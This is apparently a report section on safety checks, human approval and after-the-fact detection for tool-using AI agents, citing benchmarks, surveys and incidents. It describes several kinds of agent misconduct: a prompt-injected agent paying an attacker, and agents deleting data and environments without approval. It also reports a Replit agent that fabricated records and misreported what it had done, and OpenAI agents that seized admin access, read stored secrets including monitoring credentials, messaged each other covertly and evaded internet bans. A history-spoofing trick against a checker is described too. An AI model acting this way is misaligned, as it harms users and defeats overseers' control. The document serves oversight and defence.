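*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. An agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, it pays a supplier that appears in the account's history, and in another, it follows an instruction planted in an email and pays an attacker. Both runs end with a money transfer, and only the earlier steps show that the second recipient is suspect.

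They wrote rules that depend on earlier events in a form of temporal logic, which can express statements about the order and timing of events. Their rule for deletions and other destructive actions is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every point", ∀a means "for every action a", and ⧫ means "at some earlier time". So the rule requires an earlier approval for every destructive action. Four similar rules cover switching off protections, paying money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices.

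Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to existing recordings of agent runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%), which is far too many ordinary runs for automatic blocking. The first flag came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from individually harmless calls, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8%. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the rules would block them.

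The false flags largely result from what the benchmarks record. An AgentDojo user speaks only once, at the start, so can't approve anything the agent proposes later. None of the 6,899 runs contains an approval, so the rule amounts to "flag every destructive action". A list of suspicious words would have worked as well. In STAC, users gave approval before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks.

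AgentDojo and STAC also lack real timestamps, structured records of how each action changed the system, and labels showing which actions are reversible. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, any approval, and the state before and after. Recording approvals is feasible if the benchmark lets users respond. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, the customer gives permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

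Rules did better when they used history that the benchmark did record. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged all payments caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of ordinary runs. Flagging only payments to people who didn't appear in earlier account data lowered these figures to 70.0% and 24.0%. This model had only 25 ordinary banking runs, but the improvement also appeared in 700 runs from many models.

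An attacker may be able to write into the history as well. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to it that made the attacker look like a known recipient, and 94% of the flagged banking runs then passed. They fixed this by trusting a name only if it came back from a lookup the agent had made. The change didn't reduce detection or increase false flags, but it would still fail if the lookup tool were compromised.

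The clearest measurement of session memory is the NEXUS test, where adding memory raised detection of the harmful last step from none to all of 95 harmful sessions. In these sessions, agents leaked data over several steps, gradually gained permissions, read increasingly sensitive data, or repeated an unsafe attempt. The results show that the memory works on patterns its designers had in mind. NEXUS made no false blocks in 25 harmless sessions, but even if those sessions were typical, the true false-block rate could be as high as 14%.

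AgentTrust also tracks sessions, but its tracker made no difference in Yang's tests because they cleared the history between actions, leaving no sequence to detect. How much session memory improves checks in ordinary work remains largely unmeasured.

Here are the error rates from tests that measured both kinds of error:

| Check | Test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
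| Auto mode | Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 128 scenarios, outside test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 630 scenarios | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules and a model | Same scenarios | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| JevAct, judge model only | 260 airline changes | 68% | 1.3% |
| NEXUS | AgentHarm | About 30% | About 68% |
| Caper | Harm hidden in tools | 7.8% | 1.0% |
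| Five temporal rules | AgentDojo | 29.9% | 29.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the checks, because the cases differ in difficulty and the tests count different things. AgentTrust's last column includes warnings that let the action go ahead. Caper's misses are tasks that ended in harm, and the temporal rules' figures are for whole runs.

### Why most blocks may be false

If harmful actions are rare, even an accurate check can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its check catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Each day it stops 8 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of the actions it blocks are harmful.

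In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions the check catches, and f its false-block rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. The share of blocks that are right is then:

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Here h is only 0.00005, so the false-block rate has the most effect on the result. Catching all 10 harmful actions would add two correct blocks a day, while halving the false-block rate would remove about 500 wrong ones. Stefan Axelsson likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of a computer intrusion detector, because attacks make up such a small share of the events on a system.

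The invented company could instead check only its 4,000 riskiest actions. If these include all 10 harmful ones and the error rates stay the same, the check still stops the same 8 and wrongly blocks about 20 harmless actions, so about 29% of its blocks are correct.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The outside test of auto mode shows the danger of the first, since 51 harmful actions passed without reaching the model. The second may be too optimistic because a check is most likely to mistakenly block harmless actions that look risky. In the worst case, all 1,000 false blocks were among the riskiest 4,000 actions, and the company saves computing time but still blocks the same 1,000 harmless actions.

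This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain a much higher share of harmful actions than real work does. More than half of Yang's 630 scenarios are dangerous, so most blocks in that test are correct. At the error rates of AgentTrust's rules, the invented company would get about 9 correct blocks and 4,200 wrong ones a day.

### Delay, computing cost and lost work

Fixed rules add almost no delay. NEXUS takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, and AgentTrust's rules take about 2 milliseconds per action. Large models take longer. When Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NEXUS on 200 cases, GPT-4o needed about 1.2 seconds per plan but was better at recognising unsafe plans. At that speed, checking all 200,000 of the invented company's daily actions would make its agents wait a total of 67 hours a day. Checking only 4,000 would reduce that to 80 minutes.

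The computing cost per action is small. JevAct's judge used 2.72 seconds of processing time per request on one A100, a chip common in data centres. *Think Before You Act* assumed a price of $2 an hour. At that price, each request costs about 0.15 cents, so 200,000 requests a day would cost roughly $300 and 4,000 would cost $6. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge cost about 14 times as much per airline task.

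These prices leave out the extra work that refusals create for the agent. In the telecoms tests, GPT-4.1 processed 28% more input with JevAct than without it, not counting the proposals that JevAct rejected. For models that received few refusals, the increase was close to zero.

How much a false block disrupts the work depends on what happens next. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so Anthropic estimates that a false block adds a single retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if there is no one to ask.

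If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% per call gives a session with 200 calls a 55% chance of at least one false block. False blocks are a much bigger burden if a person has to review each one. At three minutes each, 1,000 false blocks a day would take the invented company's staff 50 hours, and 20 would take one hour.

### Evidence from live organisations

Very little of this evidence comes from organisations' real work. The studies by Reddy, Yang, Hossain, Kekatos, Wu and their colleagues, along with *Think Before You Act*, all used benchmarks, invented scenarios or recordings. Anthropic's 10,000 calls and 52 overreaching actions come from real work, but Anthropic developed the check, ran the test and employed the users.

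Anthropic has also cited production data in which serious unintended harm occurred in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions where people approved actions by hand. These figures are more useful to a company than figures on the check's verdicts, because they measure harm that took place. The difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for which tasks.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds accounts from customers. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its main business systems. Gusto, another customer, also sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy with its own checks and gives the agents narrow permissions, so any safety record at Gusto reflects all these measures together. These accounts show that companies can work with automatic checks, but they are weak evidence about error rates because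 Anthropic, which sells the product, chose the customers.

More evidence should be available soon, since many people now use such a check without choosing it. Auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A company can measure its false-block rate by logging a check's decisions for a few weeks without enforcing them, then reviewing the actions the check would have blocked. Missed harm is much harder to measure. The invented company's check allows about 199,000 actions a day, only two of them harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including either one. To find out how much harm the check misses, the company would have to plant harmful actions in a test system and count how many the check allows.

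## When does a person's approval prevent harm?

A person's approval prevents harm when that person understands the action, knows what it will change, has time to consider it and can refuse. But people approve most of what agents ask for, including dangerous requests. Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding study, and only 13.6% refused it.

### What an approver needs

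Suppose the harness had asked the engineering manager for permission before deleting the billing repository. She knows what deleting a repository means, but the request would have contained only the repository's name, not who still needed it, so she would probably have approved the deletion for the same reason the agent proposed it.

Many approval requests show a command but not its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. They give the example of an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious component. The build then reads the user's login key and changes their command-line settings, which even a careful reader could not tell from the request.

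Approvers also need time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The action must also be blocked unless the person approves it. A researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction and the agent began deleting her email. An approval gate that is only an instruction to the model fails when the model loses or ignores it, so the gate should be built into the harness or the target system.

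Even when a person's refusal is enforced, it may rule out only one way of doing something. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could get around a block on their built-in deletion tool by deleting files with a shell command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

### Approving a task, an operation or an outcome

A manager who approves a task accepts an aim, such as tidying up the repositories. If she approves an operation, she accepts one tool call, such as deleting the billing repository. If she approves an outcome, she accepts the resulting state, for example that twelve repositories remain and every program the company uses still runs.

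Huang argues that most controls apply to operations, while the harm appears in the outcome. A record might contain 47 approvals and still not show what they lead to. In the case of the three calls that together leak the customer list to a contractor, a manager could sensibly approve each call on a different day without ever agreeing to share the list.

The argument is sound, but one of Huang's main examples doesn't illustrate it well. An agent from the coding platform Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records from an investor's database, although the investor had written key restrictions in capital letters. It then invented 4,000 user records and wrongly told him the lost data was unrecoverable. Requiring approval for each operation might well have prevented the loss, because a request to delete 1,206 records is alarming on its own. Nothing in Huang's account suggests that anyone had a chance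 to refuse the deletion.

To approve an outcome, someone has to describe it well enough to check. Huang cites a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome. The company could automatically count the remaining repositories and test the programs it runs every day. It would catch the loss of the yearly billing program only if someone had thought to test that one too.

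### The Amazon outage

Huang also cites a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

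Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Huang's phrase "13-hour AWS outage" makes it sound much larger. Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources.

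The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's denial suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineer's permissions therefore allowed the agent to delete the environment, which it then decided to do.

Neither account establishes whether anyone approved the deletion. AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either an engineer agreed to this step or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second person may question a drastic step that an engineer in the middle of a repair would accept.

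### How often people refuse

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the August announcement that made auto mode the default. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, since a perfect approver would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To test whether people notice harmful requests, an organisation has to plant some among the real ones.

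In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. Testers refused only six of those 116, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised its catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

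The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify the new default.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

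One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Few people would consider that harmful, and 30 of the 34 allowed it. Without that call, the refusal rate rises to about 68%. It may have helped that the requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and that each person received only 18 of them. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

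People's descriptions of their own habits fall between these results. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges.

These answers may be too favourable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which participants could describe lapses in their oversight but often hadn't noticed them at the time.

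### What changes with experience

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its steps by hand. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening at that point is too late to prevent a deletion that takes only a moment.

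Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Reviewers of agents' code become more lenient too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents. These reviews are an approval gate for adding code to a shared project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

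Alternatively, the agents' code may have improved, which would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, and the changes had not become smaller. But all the agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this explanation out. The evidence for fatigue is therefore weaker here than in the experiment with planted commands.

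### Asking less often

Organisations can respond to approval fatigue by requesting approval only for the actions that most need a person's review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.

At the invented company with 200,000 agent actions a day, people would need 200 hours a day to review the 4,000 riskiest actions at three minutes each, and only one request in 400 would be harmful. If they reviewed only the 28 actions that the automatic check stopped, they would need 84 minutes, and eight of the 28 would be harmful, so they would have good reason to read each request. But they would never review the two harmful actions that the check allowed.

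Letting people set rules in advance also reduces requests, but it gave worse protection in Yan's experiment. A group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Their requests fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance once Yan included the time spent setting rules.

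The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved more of the overreaching actions than the other group did:

| Overreaching action | Approved, asked about every action | Approved, asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
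| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, 133 had a person's approval. The experiment doesn't show why this group approved more. Its members received requests only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, fewer requests did not lead to more refusals. A "never" rule avoids the problem because nobody has to decide again, but participants chose it only 16 times.

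### Batching requests and showing the change

People seem to give more thought to a plan than to a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests to approve a single step, according to Anthropic. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different method, so the higher rejection rate doesn't mean that they catch more harm.

The timing of a batch approval also matters. If the manager approved a plan at the start, she might see only that the agent will delete repositories nobody has changed for a year. Once the agent has found the candidates, she could review them in one list showing each repository's last change on any branch and its last user. In an earlier experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. This finding is about what participants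 preferred, not how much harm they prevented.

Showing people the changes a command would make can reveal effects that are not clear from the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent has altered or deleted instead of guessing from the command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review.

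On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. These tests show that a person could have rejected the harmful changes, but they don't show whether a tired person would have noticed them in a long list. Like Caper, YoloFS doesn't work for emails or payments.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent could also decide when to ask. Claude Code pauses to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes how William Overman and Mohsen Bayati at Stanford have studied the decision as a cooperative game, in which an agent learns when to check with a person and when to act alone.

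Letting an agent ask questions helps only when it recognises that it might be wrong. The model that mistook the billing repository for an abandoned one had no reason to ask. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often fail to recognise harm even after causing it. In 68% of cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent's questions can therefore add to a fixed rule that holds deletions, but they can't safely replace it.

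Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. A company could also use Anthropic's method to test whether its approvers are paying attention, by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and counting refusals.

### How far organisations have withdrawn human approval

Many organisations have stopped requiring approval for at least some actions. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said their AI now decides or does things that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Help Net Security also reports that roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment unchecked. About a quarter said an agent had started an action that nobody had approved.

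The 70% includes every organisation that has moved in this direction, so a company that stopped approving calendar invitations would count the same as one that stopped approving deletions. Removing approval can be sensible if an automatic check replaces it, as the results for auto mode suggest. The figure is also compatible with the 38% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey who require approval when an agent exceeds its scope, because a company can drop approval for routine work and keep it for exceptions.

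The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems can act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Pogorelec names no sponsor, but quotes only one executive, the head of the technology consultancy Avanade.

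These percentages cover much more than agents. One of the five types is robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps and is meant to run without someone approving each one. Another is text-generating tools, whose output may have no effect until a person uses it. The survey is better evidence that managers are dissatisfied with existing approval. Of the respondents, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and the same share wanted faster authorisation. A company that speeds up approval by giving each request less attention will make approval a weaker safeguard.

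### What rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, so an agent that tidies repositories would normally fall outside the rule. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

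Huang objects that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify the level at which oversight must operate. A person who approves every operation may satisfy a company's procedure without knowing the operations' combined effect. Singapore's framework for AI agents is more detailed, calling for risk assessment, limited permissions, testing and continuous monitoring. But Huang argues that it still relies largely on someone identifying in advance which actions are risky or where to intervene.

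Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that financial regulators in Britain, under the senior managers regime, and in Australia, where the regulator is APRA, expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI. That person needn't approve each action, but has a reason to find out whether the approvers ever refuse one.

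## How are harmful actions found afterwards, and how long does it take?

Most organisations say they need hours to find and contain a harmful action by an AI agent. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 took much longer to notice. The UK AI Security Institute noticed its agents' harmful actions after about three days, and OpenAI noticed after eight. An agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for at least six weeks.

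### From a record to a response

Detection reduces a very large number of records to a few cases that a person examines. For the agent that tidies repositories, it could work like this:

1. The company collects records. The hosting service logs each deletion, the harness logs each tool call, and both send copies to a store that the agent can't alter.
2. A program joins the records of one run, using the session's identifier or, if there isn't one, the account name and the time.
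3. The program compares the run with rules, such as "no agent deletes more than five repositories in an hour", or with the agent's normal behaviour.
4. If the run breaks a rule or looks unusual, the program raises an alert and marks how urgent it is.
5. An analyst judges whether the action was harmful, sometimes after a model has sorted the alerts.
6. Someone responds by removing the agent's access, looking for other damage and starting repairs.

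A rule finds only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated. Comparing a run with normal behaviour can reveal other kinds, but it also flags harmless new behaviour, such as an agent's first use of a tool. Some companies instead compare an agent's behaviour with its approved purpose. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a product from JetStream Security that keeps a "blueprint" of a company's agents and the area each should work in. Jared Phipps, JetStream's chief operating officer, gives the example of a flight-scheduling agent that tries to order computers.

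Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes adding up the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked. If the total is longer than the time left before unacceptable harm, the intervention will come too late to prevent it. If the tidying agent went on to delete the other thirty-nine repositories at one every ten seconds, the company would have six and a half minutes to save any of them.

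Legal limits can also hinder the first step. Help Net Security reports that 46% of respondents to the Trellix survey named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, making it the most common answer.

### Why the lost repository might raise no alert

Suppose the company has all six steps in place when the agent deletes the billing repository. A rule that flags refused or unauthorised requests does not flag the deletion, because the agent's account had permission to delete. Comparing the deletion with the agent's purpose does not reveal a problem either, since the agent's job is to remove old repositories. If the agent did the same job last quarter, the deletion also matches its normal behaviour.

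The limit of five deletions an hour might produce an alert, but it would also produce one after every large tidying session, including the harmless ones. The analyst who opens the alert finds that the engineering manager asked for the work and that nobody had changed the repository's main version for fourteen months, so it is reasonable to close the alert. The Cloud Security Alliance says investigators in such cases have to work out whether the agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what someone configured it to do, but here the agent is doing both.

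An alert for every deletion would include this one, but the analyst would still need to know that finance runs the program once a year. More records of the agent's behaviour wouldn't show that. The company would have to compare the deletion with another source, such as a list of the programs each department has run in the past thirteen months and the repositories that hold them. The list has to go back more than twelve months, or it might leave out a yearly program. A nightly comparison could then raise an alert the next morning, eight days before finance noticed.

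### What the reported times measure

In a survey for Cequence Security, EMA asked organisations how they would detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 32.2% said they could do it automatically within minutes. Nearly 55% said they would need hours and manual steps, 8% said they would find the action at a scheduled review, and 4% said they would learn of it only after it had a measurable impact.

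These estimates can apply only to agents the organisation knows about, and in the same survey 47% could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity found that detection and response take five hours or longer at 58% of organisations. It is unclear from the published summary whether this time is counted from the agent's action or from the first sign of trouble. If it is counted from the first sign, the full delay between action and response may be much longer.

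Trellix's respondents reported taking about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. These times cover all insider incidents, most of which people caused, so they don't show how long incidents caused by agents take. Those may take longer, since 79% of respondents said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

The three surveys' results are broadly consistent. About two thirds of EMA's respondents can't respond within minutes, and a little over half of the Alliance's respondents need at least five hours. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 1,800 calls in five hours and 5,400 in fifteen.

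Working out what an agent did also takes longer than finding the agent. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes, IT Brew reports.

All such figures are probably too low, because they can't include incidents that nobody has found. Suppose a company has ten incidents. It finds eight after seven hours each and one after 60 days, and never finds the tenth. The median detection time for the nine it found is seven hours and the mean is almost seven days, but neither figure includes the tenth. A respondent asked for a typical time would probably say seven hours.

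### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

Three incidents with published dates give a better idea of the delays, but they are too few to show what is typical. Two happened during tests with reduced safeguards.

| Incident | Harmful actions | First noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July, at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the runs after five and a half hours and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
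| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The alert concerned unusual use of accounts on OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still active, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face.

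Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these were credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The two companies found the link by comparing their records, neither of which would have been enough alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

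OpenAI had also missed earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software store, and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber-security test, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
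- On 5 July, after the software store had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The alert of 27 June resembles the one for the tidying agent. The system flagged the activity and people traced it to the right run, but the run was an authorised test of hacking skills, so suspicious behaviour had an innocent explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

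Most of the evidence about these missed signs comes from OpenAI. The company asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Working out what had happened took far longer than stopping it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The Record reports that the company tried to use leading AI models for this, but their safety filters blocked part of the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also got help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A security team that plans to use a model for investigations should therefore check beforehand whether the model will analyse an attack.

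Hugging Face's public account also changed as the evidence came in. Its first notice reported access to a limited set of internal data, and on 27 July it added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) says later edits corrected the length of the attack. METR (2026) visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, the last time because the transcripts OpenAI had supplied earlier were incomplete.

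#### The Medicare portal

In June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. Help Net Security reports that the agent is not believed to have reached personal medical information. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a second-hand account in Macedonian, describes the agent as an OpenAI agent and says that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic inquiry into whether the incident affected other government systems.

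The access took place on 18 June and was discovered in August, six to eleven weeks later. The government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. At least ten days of that delay came after the discovery, so better monitoring of the agent would not have prevented them. During that time the portal's owner had no reason to check its other systems.

The agent's assignment was the closest of the three to what an office agent might do, because it was ordinary research and the other two were hacking tests.

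#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, a government institute, tests what AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise, in which agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of a test system. The team running the exercise started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

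That hour was only the time taken to respond, as the harmful activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. AISI writes that its general security monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact", and that monitoring built for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Responding quickly was easier here than in most companies because a single team was running the exercise and could stop everything without interrupting customers.

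The alert concerned one run. AISI then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert review, and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 runs. Most were part of one connected series of actions by a single agent. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, largely because a maintainer of the software project rejected the malicious change.

At both AISI and OpenAI, the alert came from a side effect of the agents' behaviour, such as odd network traffic or account use. An agent that works through ordinary accounts and approved connections leaves fewer such signs.

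### What a review of whole runs can find

A pre-action check that examines only one call can't detect a pattern spread over hundreds of runs. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages by leaving small files in the shared software store. One such file looks harmless on its own, and its purpose becomes clear only when someone reads it with the others.

Examining many runs together also revealed the cause of the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks in the test that OpenAI was running, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI concluded that tasks which may be impossible were a major reason why agents began probing their surroundings. The remedy is to fix the tasks, which no one would have identified by judging calls one at a time.

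Review can also reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

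Organisations can also use records of past harm to test checks that run before an action. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review from its coding agent, Codex, on recorded sessions. In this review, a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. Because the sessions came from a known attack, the test doesn't measure how often the review would block ordinary work. The agents might also have tried something else after a refusal.

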